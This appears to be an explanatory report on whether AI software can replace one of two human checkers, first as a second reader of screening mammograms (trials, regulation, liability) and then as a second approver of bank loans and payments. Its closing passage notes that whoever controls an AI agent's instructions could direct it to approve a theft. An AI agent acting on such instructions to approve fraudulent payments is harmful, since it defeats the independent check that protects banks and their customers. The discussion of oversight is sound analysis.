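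BreastScreen Australia's national accreditation standards require at least two independent readings, and at least one of the readers must be a radiologist. The other may be a different kind of trained reader, such as a breast physician. The word "reader" does not exclude software as plainly as "radiologist" does, but the standards also set requirements for readers' training and the number of images they read, and these requirements make sense only for people. BRAIx, a research project that involves BreastScreen Victoria, has developed AI for this work, but the project does not change who counts as a reader for accreditation.

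Sweden and Denmark have gone furthest in using AI as a reader, with less involvement from their national regulators than one might expect. Regions run the screening programmes in both countries. Reading by two radiologists was standard practice, but it was based more on professional and European guidelines than on a statute that defined a reader. A region or hospital could therefore change the practice without parliament amending a law.

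Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began sorting mammograms with AI in November 2021. One experienced radiologist reads the images that the software rates as likely to be normal, and two read the rest. In 2023, after its own trial, Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm began routinely using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. Radiologists still decide together whether to recall a woman whose images the software or the remaining reader has flagged. A region and a hospital made these decisions, which do not show that a national regulator in either country has declared software equal to a radiologist.

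The guideline group of the European Commission's Initiative on Breast Cancer suggests using two readers instead of one, with consensus or arbitration when they disagree. This recommendation is conditional and does not bind national programmes. The group's advice on AI up to 2025 favoured using software to assist two human readers over using it to replace one of them.

| Programme | Source of the two-reader rule | Who may read | AI as a reader | Main reason |
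|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Programme guidance; the regulations require only one person | Qualified operators, including radiographers | Not approved in September 2024; allowed within EDITH since November 2026 | Too little evidence on the whole pathway |
| Germany | Binding directive and contract | Two doctors | Aid only, under the rules as they stood in 2025 | The texts specify doctors |
| France | Ministerial order | Two radiologists | Cannot be one of the two, under the rules as they stood in 2025 | The order specifies radiologists |
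| Australia | National accreditation standards | Two readers, at least one a radiologist | Research use, as of 2025 | The standards assume trained people |
| Denmark, Capital Region | Regional practice | Radiologists | Decides which images need only one radiologist, since 2021 | Shortage of radiologists |
| Sweden, Capio S:t Göran | Hospital and regional practice | Radiologists | Replaces one of the two, since 2023 | The hospital's own trial, and radiologists' workload |
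| European Commission guideline group | Non-binding recommendation | Two readers | Aid to two readers, in advice up to 2025 | Limited evidence for replacing a reader |

The wording of a rule predicts AI's status better than the date of the evidence does, since all these programmes have access to the same published trials. Programmes that wrote "doctor" or "radiologist" into a binding text need a formal amendment before software can count as a reader, whereas those that relied on practice have been able to experiment. The looser systems are not necessarily better, because a hospital can change its practice with much less public argument than an amendment, which requires someone to state reasons and invites objections.

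### Why a certified product may still not count

Companies that sell AI for mammography often advertise that it has a CE mark or another regulator's clearance. Either one allows them to sell the product as a medical device but does not make it a reader under the screening rules.

In the EU, a manufacturer states what its device is for, and for software of this kind an independent body checks the evidence that it is safe and performs as intended. Device law leaves health authorities to decide whether a screening programme needs two doctors, one doctor, or one doctor and software. A German clinic that replaced one of its two doctors with a certified product would still break the directive.

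A centre outside the EDITH trial may not use an AI tool from the trial as its second reader. The trial's ISRCTN entry says each centre uses "one approved AI tool", and the University of Warwick tells women that the AI has proved as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer in a mammogram. But the committee's questions are about the whole pathway, which approval and accuracy do not cover.

A product's stated purpose can also be an obstacle. Suppose a manufacturer certified its software to help a radiologist who makes the final judgement. A hospital that used it as an independent reader would be using it for a purpose the manufacturer had not claimed and the independent body had not checked. The hospital would need to read the product's instructions as well as look for the certification mark.

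The software's performance also depends on where it is used. A threshold that works with one maker's X-ray machines may produce too many alarms with another's. The EDITH researchers therefore plan to compare, near the end of the trial, how well each AI tool works with each maker's machines. A human reader who moves to a new hospital also has to adapt, but colleagues will notice if the reader's recall rate suddenly doubles.

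A radiologist changes little from one year to the next, but software may be replaced within months by a new version, which may make different mistakes. Respondents to the British consultation called the algorithms "short lived" and suggested a national set of test images to check each version. The committee supported the idea but warned that if a company tries many versions on the same images and keeps the best, the score will overstate how well the product performs. A screening programme that admits software as a reader therefore has to decide whether it is admitting the product or only one version of it, and who must test the next version before it reads anyone's images.

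The EU's AI Act does not close this gap either, because its two-person rule does not cover mammograms. One competent overseer could be enough for AI medical devices that the Act classes as high-risk.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

Suppose a woman in the sorting group has a low AI score, and the one expert who reads her images finds nothing. Eighteen months later she discovers a lump that turns out to be cancer, and other experts who look back at the earlier images can see a faint shadow. Under ordinary double reading, two people would have missed the shadow and each would have recorded an opinion under their own name, but in this case only one person did.

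In England, that one person remains professionally responsible for the evaluation, according to the IR(ME)R guidance. The employer, which in breast screening is the organisation contracted to provide the service, remains legally responsible for complying with the regulations even if it delegates tasks. But these duties concern how a clinic uses X-rays. Whether the woman receives compensation depends mainly on the law of negligence, and she would normally sue the NHS trust, which is liable for its staff's mistakes.

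To win, she must show that the reader fell below the standard of a reasonably competent one, because screening misses some cancers even when everyone does the job well. English courts can be demanding about that standard. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), a case about cervical smears, the Court of Appeal accepted that a screener should not report a slide as negative without being confident that it was. A reader who saw the shadow, doubted it and dismissed it because the AI score was low would have a weak defence.

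She might argue instead that the trust should have used two human readers. This would be a strong argument outside the trial, because the programme requires two and has not approved a substitute. In the trial, the trust can point to a protocol approved by an ethics committee and an information sheet that told her she could opt out. She would also have to prove that a second person would probably have spotted the cancer. If a second reader catches, say, 30% of the cancers that the first one misses, an individual woman will usually be unable to prove this, even though a second human reader would have helped many women in the group.

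The software's record could help her in a different case, where the AI gave a high score and human arbitrators overruled it. The log would show the exact warning and who dismissed it. Human readers have always risked blame for overruling a colleague who disagreed with them, but with an AI reader, every dismissed warning leaves a score that a lawyer can put to expert witnesses in court. This may tempt arbitrators to recall women they would otherwise have reassured.

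Suing the manufacturer would be difficult. The maker disclosed that its program misses one cancer in ten, so missing this one does not by itself make the program defective. The woman would need to show something more, such as a fault in an update or a failure with her hospital's X-ray machines that the maker should have found. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but lawyers disagree about whether software supplied on its own is a product under the Act.

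The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product, and it covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A woman in Stockholm or Copenhagen may therefore find it easier to claim against the maker of a new AI reader than a woman in Cambridge would. She can still sue the hospital for its own failings.

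Hospitals that buy AI readers may try to settle liability by contract, with the manufacturer promising to cover part of any claim. Such a promise decides who pays in the end, but it does not bind the patient. In 2020 Ireland's Supreme Court held the health service liable for mistakes by a private laboratory it had hired to read cervical smears. A service that buys its second reading from a software company should expect to be held liable for the software's mistakes too.

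EDITH's sponsors have taken out insurance for the study, and the University of Warwick promises that the sponsors will address any harm a woman suffers. Neither commitment determines who would be responsible if AI became a routine second reader. The human reader would then be answerable for every all-clear, with no colleague who had examined the same images and agreed.

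## What the screening trials show about replacing one reader with AI

A second human reader finds some cancers that the first one misses, but also causes more unnecessary recalls. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports both effects in 99,013 examinations. The first radiologist recalled 3.0% of the women and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000. A second radiologist, who did not know the first one's opinion, raised the recall rate to 3.6% and detection to 7.0 per 1,000. That meant 82 more cancers found, about one for every 1,200 second readings, and 530 more unnecessary recalls.

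Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, cite studies in which double reading with arbitration raised detection by 6% to 15%. The effect of double reading depends heavily on whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers who can see it copy some of the first reader's recalls, which bypasses arbitration and adds false alarms. Second readers could see the first opinion at most of the NHS services discussed below, so researchers there compared AI with a second reader who was not fully independent.

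A British trial published in 2008 had already tested replacing that reader with an earlier kind of detection software. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, by Gilbert and colleagues, reports that two readers and one reader using the software both found about seven cancers per 1,000 women, but the software raised the recall rate from 3.4% to 3.9%.

### Replacement, agreement and sorting

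Researchers have since tested three arrangements that save human readings. It is easy to confuse them:

- Replacement: one person and the AI read every image. If they disagree, people arbitrate.
- Agreement: the AI's opinion counts only when it matches the first reader's. Otherwise a second person reads the image as usual.
- Sorting: the AI scores every image. One person reads those with a low score, and two people read the rest.

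All three would break a rule, such as Germany's, that requires two people to read every image. They differ in how much they leave to one person.

| Arrangement | Images that only one person reads | Can one person and the AI recall a woman? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | All except those that go to arbitration | Yes, unless the clinic arbitrates every recall |
| Agreement | Those on which the AI agrees with the first reader | Yes, unless the AI's opinion counts only for normal images |
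| Sorting | Those with a low score | Yes, unless the clinic requires a second opinion for recalls |

A rule would be easier to meet if it required two people only before a recall, much as the AI Act requires them only before action on a match. A screening program that replaced one reader with AI could comply with such a rule if two people discussed every proposed recall.

AI can also work alongside two human readers, which breaks neither kind of rule but adds work. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a service where people rechecked images that two readers had cleared but the AI had flagged. They found 24 more cancers, an increase of 7%, and recalled 70 more women.

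### Replacement on old images

Most studies of replacement use images from past screening rounds. Researchers combine the first reader's recorded opinion with the AI's output and calculate what would have happened. They have to guess how people would have settled disagreements that never arose.

Sharma and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI on 275,900 examinations from Britain and Hungary. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, they used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion. In cases without arbitration, the two readers had agreed, so the simulation dismissed any warning the AI raised against the first reader's opinion. The AI flagged 111 interval cancers, but the simulation counted only 27 of them as detected.

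Even with this handicap, one human reader and an AI matched two human readers on detection and recall, within the researchers' 10% margin. Using the AI would have cut human work by 30% to 45%, although the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

A Dutch team at Radboud university medical centre made the opposite assumption and counted every warning. In *AI as an independent second reader*, Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) ran an AI on 42,236 mammograms from 2016 to 2018. One reader plus the AI would have halved the number of human readings and missed nine of the 291 cancers that two people had found. But the pair would also have flagged 29 of 102 interval cancers and 38 of 187 cancers that appeared later still. The recall rate would have risen from 2.9% to 5.0%, so the researchers conclude that replacing a reader with AI needs effective arbitration. The Netherlands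 was not using AI in screening when the study appeared. Radboudumc quotes Ritse Mann, one of the researchers, blaming the logistics of a national programme and IT systems that were not ready.

### What happens when people arbitrate

Two linked papers on Google's system show how much the guess about arbitration matters. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on images from 115,973 women at five NHS services and followed the women's records for 39 months to count cancers that the original readers had missed. The AI alone flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader flagged 7.54. These figures compare one reader with another, although HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) presents them as the effect of using AI as the second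 reader. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing one reader with the AI would raise detection before arbitration by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) then had people arbitrate. Working in pairs, 22 readers settled 8,732 cases from two London services. After arbitration, one human reader with AI found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women and two human readers found 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

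Arbitration removed most of the potential gain. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of future interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

Some of these dismissals were defensible. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer's location was known. The arbitrators could often compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. They also rejected 2,307 of the AI's false alarms. If they had accepted every warning they dismissed, they would have recalled about 25 women without cancer for each one with it, compared with the study's usual figure of about four.

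Arbitration also uses up some of the time that replacement saves. Cases needing it more than doubled at one service and rose by 22% at the other, which already arbitrated every recall. Assuming that arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, Warren and colleagues found that total reading time still fell by 40%.

### ScreenTrustCAD: three readers for every woman

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that used new images rather than old ones. Two radiologists and an AI each read the images of 55,581 women at Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm, without seeing one another's opinions. If any of the three saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each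 combination of readers would have found.

One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250. The AI alone flagged 19 cancers and the second radiologist alone flagged eight, which accounts for the difference of 11. Replacing a person with AI therefore changes which cancers are missed, and some women would have been better off with the second radiologist.

The AI and the first radiologist together flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but slightly fewer were recalled after discussion. The radiologists trusted a colleague's flag much more than the AI's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6% of women flagged by only the AI, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. That is about five cancers found per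 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone and ten per 1,000 flagged by the AI alone, despite the lower recall rate for the AI's flags.

Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists hesitated because they knew two colleagues had already seen nothing wrong. If the AI had actually replaced one reader, only one colleague would have passed the images, so the radiologists might have given the AI's warnings more weight.

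The study cannot show whether replacing one reader with AI leads to more or fewer interval cancers. All the women had the same three readers, so no separate group relied on only one radiologist and the AI.

### MASAI: a randomised trial of sorting

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two separate groups between April 2021 and December 2022, one with ordinary double reading and the other with AI. In the AI group, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

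*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings, and 5.0 in the other group. Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm, so the number of interval cancers matters more.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the group without AI had 1.76. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which is within that limit but does not prove that AI reduces them. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and the share of healthy women who had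 a false alarm was the same in both.

MASAI is the best evidence that one human reader can safely be enough for many women. It is weaker evidence for replacing a reader with AI, because the trial kept two radiologists for the images that most needed them. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of the AI's sorting of images from the benefit of its marks on them, and the marks might have helped two human readers just as much.

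### GEMINI and PRAIM: agreement and assistance

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen in which two people read the images of 10,889 women as usual while an AI ran in the background. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had served as second reader whenever it and the first reader both found nothing wrong. Human readings would have fallen by 37% and recalls by 12%, without losing any of the 106 cancers that routine reading found. With so few cancers, though, the true loss could still be nearly 3% of the cancers that routine reading finds.

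Letting the AI's agreement count for recalls as well would have saved up to 44% of readings and missed one cancer. In GEMINI, people also looked again at 1,345 examinations that only the AI had flagged, and found 11 more cancers. The researchers preferred to combine this extra look with agreement on normal images.

The German PRAIM study is much larger, but it did not test any of the three arrangements, because two radiologists still read every image. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI support with 201,079 for whom neither did. After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without.

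The adjustment matters because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and they used it more often for images it had classified as normal. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The software's warnings helped radiologists find 204 cancers in images they had first judged normal.

The next table covers the studies in which people dealt with the AI's warnings. Detection rates can be compared only within a row, because the programmes screen different women and the researchers counted cancers over different periods.

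| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers per 1,000, with AI and without | Recall rate, with AI and without | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replacement | 4.7 and 4.5 | 2.8% and 2.9% | Half the initial readings |
| Google system, NHS arbitration study | Replacement | 7.8 and 7.6 | 3.9% and 4.2% | 40% less time |
| MASAI | Sorting, plus marks on images | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 44% fewer readings |
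| GEMINI | Agreement on normal images, plus an extra look | 10.7 and 9.7 | About 4.5% in both | Up to 31% fewer readings |
| PRAIM | Help for two readers | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% | No readings removed |

Much of this research has commercial ties. Employees of the software's maker co-wrote each of the PRAIM, GEMINI and Google papers, and the maker of the AI in ScreenTrustCAD helped fund that study. The Swedish government and cancer charities funded MASAI.

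### Readers who know that a machine is the other reader

In the simulations, the first readers gave their opinions expecting a human colleague to look as well. The same is true of ScreenTrustCAD and GEMINI, although they took place in working clinics. None of the replacement studies measured whether radiologists read differently when the only other reader is an AI. MASAI's results include any such effect, because many of its radiologists were the only human reader.

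PRAIM hints that the effect could be harmful. Its software labelled more than half of all examinations "normal". Radiologists who used it spent a median of 16 seconds on those and 30 seconds on examinations with no label, which may be reasonable because the images were easier. But they found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. Radiologists without AI support, who could not see the label, found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so it might not be the cause.

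Doctors who use AI may also lose skill. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes between the two periods could explain the drop. If mammogram readers lost skill in the same way, a trial lasting a year or two could miss it.

A threshold chosen on old images may not suit new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, using a threshold they had set on images from 2016 and without letting the results affect care. At first the software flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, more than twice as many as the first human readers did, and the team had to adjust it after about two weeks. In live use, the extra cases would have gone to arbitration.

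### Deaths and overdiagnosis

Screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but none of MASAI's three reports examined deaths. A trial measuring deaths would need many more women and years of follow-up, so interval cancers have to serve as a substitute.

Detection rates alone are a poorer guide, because some of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms. Finding these cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. In PRAIM, AI screening found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous. MASAI is more reassuring on this point, because the AI group caught a larger share of invasive cancers but not of in situ ones.

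### How far the results meet the regulators' conditions

The British studies that the UK National Screening Committee found to be missing in 2021 now exist. Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for any ethnic group, but their mixed-ethnicity group included only 21 women with cancer, too few to settle the question.

The committee also wanted a comparison of whole screening pathways. MASAI provides one, but it tested only sorting, used one AI product, and took place in a country that screens women more often than Britain does. Nobody has yet published an equivalent trial of replacing one reader with AI, though EDITH should provide one.

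Replacing one reader with AI may not meet EDITH's target of detecting at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. In both studies where people settled disagreements between the AI and the first reader, detection rose by about 0.2 per 1,000. In MASAI, where AI sorted the scans, it rose by 1.4 per 1,000. The main argument for replacement is therefore that it saves radiologists' time without finding fewer cancers.

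## Splitting duties in banks: when a second person is required and when software is enough

Unlike a radiologist who misses a tumour, a bank employee who approves a false payment may be doing it deliberately to steal the money. Banks therefore need a second reviewer who is both accurate and independent of the first, and a program's low error rate is not evidence that it is independent. People use the term "four-eyes principle" for three different bank rules, which differ in how much they allow software to do.

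### Three rules with one name

Under Article 13 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, supervisors may license a bank only if at least two persons effectively direct its business. Article 9(6) of MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, sets the same condition for investment firms. Software cannot be one of the two because it is not a person. MiFID II lets member states license a firm run by a single natural person if other arrangements ensure sound management, but this exception does not let software count as the second person.

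Article 13 governs how the firm is run. It does not require both directors to approve a loan, or even to know about it. A bank with two qualified directors could let one clerk send €10 million alone without breaching the article, though it would breach other rules.

*Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), known as MaRisk, is a circular from the German financial supervisor BaFin that explains how banks should organise their risk management under the Banking Act. It generally requires two approving votes for a loan, one from the sales side of the bank (*Markt*) and one from the risk side (*Marktfolge*). The two sides must report to different members of the management. Approval by two salespeople would not satisfy this rule, because both work for the department that wants to make the loan.

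The current text dates from 30 June 2026, and BaFin (2026) gave banks until 1 January 2027 to meet any additional requirements. It no longer covers banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, which include Germany's largest. Some of these banks may keep applying parts of it voluntarily, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026). Germany's clearest two-vote rule therefore binds mainly savings banks, cooperative banks and other smaller lenders.

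The third kind of rule is a general duty to keep good controls. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects banks to segregate duties, and to use dual control or other countermeasures where one person or team has conflicting tasks. US banking agencies require banks to consider dual control and segregation of duties for staff with access to customer information, and to adopt them where appropriate. These duties leave the most room for software, because a bank can often argue that an automatic control protects it as well as a second employee would.

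### One loan, two votes

Suppose a bakery chain asks a German savings bank for €2 million to build a second plant. A relationship manager on the sales side enters the application and collects the company's accounts. A valuer who takes no part in the credit decision estimates what the site is worth, and software uses the accounts to assign the loan to a risk class. The relationship manager then casts the sales side's vote.

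A credit analyst casts the vote for the risk side. At a minimum, BaFin requires the analyst to check whether the sales side's reasoning is sound and whether the size and form of the loan are defensible, but not to repeat the relationship manager's work. The analyst must have access to all the important documents. The analyst usually knows that the sales side is in favour, and both votes may appear in one document. This would not count as independent double reading in a screening programme, but BaFin relies on the analyst's position outside the sales department.

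If the votes differ, the bank must refuse the loan or pass it to a higher level. When a committee decides, its voting rules must prevent the other members from outvoting the risk side. But a managing director with personal lending authority can still approve the loan alone, even if the risk side voted against it. If the director's decision departs from the votes, the bank must highlight it in its risk report.

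Before the bank pays out the loan, it must check that the right people made the decision and that the bakery has met the conditions in the contract. BaFin allows banks to make these checks under their usual four-eyes procedure. In a typical bank, one employee then enters the transfer, another releases it, and someone in accounts later reconciles the loan ledger with the payments made. The bank must also check that the bakery spends the loan on the plant.

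### When software decides alone

Many loans need only one vote. BaFin lets each bank decide, based on risk, which lending is not "risk-relevant", and suggests that this will usually include standardised retail loans. Loans that come through third parties can also need only one internal vote, for instance when a customer's own bank has already assessed an application to a development bank. Very small banks, with average total assets of up to €1 billion over four years, may drop the two-vote requirement even for risk-relevant loans if the management handles and decides those loans itself.

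For loans that need only one vote, software can replace a person. A bank must specify the products, customer segments and amounts for which it allows automated credit decisions. It must also describe the powers of each human decision-maker and any use of automated models. These requirements follow the European Banking Authority's 2020 loan origination guidelines, which BaFin lists among the texts that MaRisk implements. Someone who wants €5,000 for a used car may therefore get an answer within seconds, without an employee looking at the application.

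EU data protection law limits banks' freedom to leave lending decisions to software. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it. The applicant may then be entitled to have a person review the case.

For the car loan, the bank first decides that one vote is enough and then automates that vote, so the software does not replace a second reviewer. Similarly, a country could waive the two-person check for police and then rely on an algorithm.

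It is less clear whether software could cast the risk side's vote on the bakery loan. BaFin requires different employees to perform incompatible tasks, and refers to "the employee responsible" for the risk side's vote. But a bank could argue that its risk department votes through a model it controls, since the votes formally belong to departments and BaFin does not expressly limit automated decisions to loans that need only one vote. The better reading is that an employee must cast the vote, even if a model does much of the analysis, but the circular does not settle the point.

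MaRisk also requires banks to place responsibility for developing the risk classification procedure, and for monitoring how staff use it, outside the sales side. Otherwise salespeople could adjust the software's formula until the bakery's loan looked safe, and the analyst on the risk side would start from a figure the sales side had chosen. Banks must validate their models regularly and be able to show how inputs affect outputs, and BaFin explicitly applies these requirements to AI.

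### One payment, three people

A large payment usually goes through a similar series of people. On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, had to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor there checked it, and a Citibank manager in the United States approved it. The software then released the money.

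Citibank mistakenly sent Revlon's lenders almost $900 million. For technical reasons, the staff had entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and they meant to keep the principal in an internal account. That required changing three fields, but all three people handling the payment believed that changing one was enough. They saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the bank won the right to recover it only after two years and an appeal.

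Three people took part, one more than the usual two, and nobody was trying to steal. Software that only stopped people from approving their own entries would have missed the mistake, because each step was done by a different person. A simple rule comparing the amount leaving the bank with the interest due would have caught it, because the amount was more than 100 times the interest, though that rule is easier to think of in hindsight.

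The table shows what software commonly does at each step of these transactions.

| Step | Who is responsible | What software does | Does it replace a person's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loan: sales vote | Relationship manager | Calculates the risk class | No, it informs the vote |
| Business loan: risk vote | Credit analyst | Blocks anyone who has already voted for the sales side | No, it enforces the second vote |
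| Business loan: payout | Loan administrator | Holds the money until staff confirm the conditions | No, it enforces the check |
| Small consumer loan: decision | The bank, within limits it has set | Accepts or refuses | Yes |
| Payment: entry | Payments clerk | Rejects invalid accounts and amounts above the clerk's limit | No |
| Payment: approval | A second employee | Refuses approval from the login that entered the payment | No, it enforces the second approval |
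| Payment: release | A third employee, or no one | Screens for sanctions and sends the money after the last approval | Often |
| Payment: reconciliation | An employee who did neither of the earlier steps | Matches records and lists differences | For routine matches; people investigate the rest |

In three of the eight rows, software makes it harder to skip a vote, check or approval required from a person. BaFin requires this kind of protection because banks must keep functions separate when computers do the processing. The software does not assess whether a payment is sensible, so if a bank counted its block on self-approval as the second reviewer, only one person would be reviewing the payment.

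Software also replaces approvals that banks once gave by hand. When a bank raises its limit for one-person payments from €10,000 to €50,000, payments between those amounts no longer need a second employee's approval, and software checks them against the limit instead. People still make a judgement, but only once, when they set the limit.

### What supervisors have said about AI agents

An AI agent can do more than enforce a fixed limit. It can read an invoice, compare it with a contract, decide whether the payment makes sense and approve it. Would a supervisor accept the agent as the second approver?

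US banking agencies have left the question open. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), replacing guidance from 2011. A footnote calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving", excludes both from the guidance, and says a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for such systems.

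SR 26-2 also excludes fixed, rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory, such as a simple payment limit or a self-approval block. The guidance therefore covers a traditional credit-scoring model, but not the simplest or most advanced software that might approve a payment.

The guidance's closest equivalent to a two-person rule is "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model. The agencies expect the "individuals" who do this to have enough expertise, independence and influence to get the model changed. They check the model, and no one has to check each loan it approves. The agencies also advise banks to consider whether several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. The same question would make sense for two AI approvers if the guidance covered them.

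The agencies say that failure to follow SR 26-2 will not lead to supervisory criticism, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that examiners will therefore keep asking who challenges a bank's AI agents and which named person is accountable for each one.

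In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. They had not yet done so in July, according to *Response to Consultation*, a submission by GOLDAi, a company with a commercial interest in AI controls for banks.

A rule from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, is harder to reconcile with an AI approver. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires firms to have procedures for "review by a registered principal, evidenced in writing" of all transactions in their investment banking or securities business. A registered principal is a manager who has qualified and registered with FINRA, which a program can't do. FINRA's *Consolidated Supervision Rules* (2014), the notice that introduced the rule, explains that firms must designate principals with the authority to supervise.

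Software can still do much of the checking. FINRA allows risk-based review, so a principal need not examine every trade in detail if the system directs attention to the riskiest ones. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral and suggests that a firm using generative AI for supervision consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. In effect, a principal may use AI to help review trades but remains the reviewer.

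FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Fined for Self-Supervision by Firm Principals* describes a firm that had moved from manual to automated review of its trades. FINRA fined it $10,000 because its procedures let principals approve their own trading for customers, and the automated system did not make up for the missing second principal. FINRA also criticised the firm because its procedures still described the manual reviews.

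FINRA has become more specific about AI agents. Its 2026 report lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" among the risks and advises firms to consider where a human should be involved. In January 2026 it asked firms how they were approaching the technology (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). Its next annual report came out on 7 December. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that a quarter of member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA now suggests that firms give agents narrow access to systems, keep detailed logs of what they do, decide who can shut them down, and keep them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes.

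An agent that has no access to the payment system can't approve a payment. Restricting access this way is the closest any of these supervisors has come to addressing whether an AI can be one of the two checkers, but it is only a suggested practice for brokerage firms and doesn't bind them or the banks.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities in major economies. On 10 June the FSB (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for using AI, including one on human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB planned to issue a final report later in the year, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* (2026).

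The FSB's draft says that people can't monitor large numbers of agent decisions in real time, according to GOLDAi. In one of its case studies, an agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's fraud team reviews and approves each rule before software applies it to payments. People check perhaps a few dozen rules instead of millions of transactions. Because nobody reviews the individual payments, this arrangement would not satisfy a rule that requires a person to approve each one.

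In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to keep a human in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that also cover AI agents.

MaRisk, SR 26-2 and FINRA's 2026 report do not settle whether an AI agent may be the second approver of a loan or payment. A bank that wants to use one has to infer the answer from rules written for employees and from the purpose of requiring two approvals.

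### Two agents under one administrator

To prevent mistakes, a bank needs a second reviewer who is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. To prevent fraud, it must ensure that no one person can obtain both approvals. A very accurate AI agent may meet the first requirement but not the second, because whoever controls its instructions can tell it to approve a theft.

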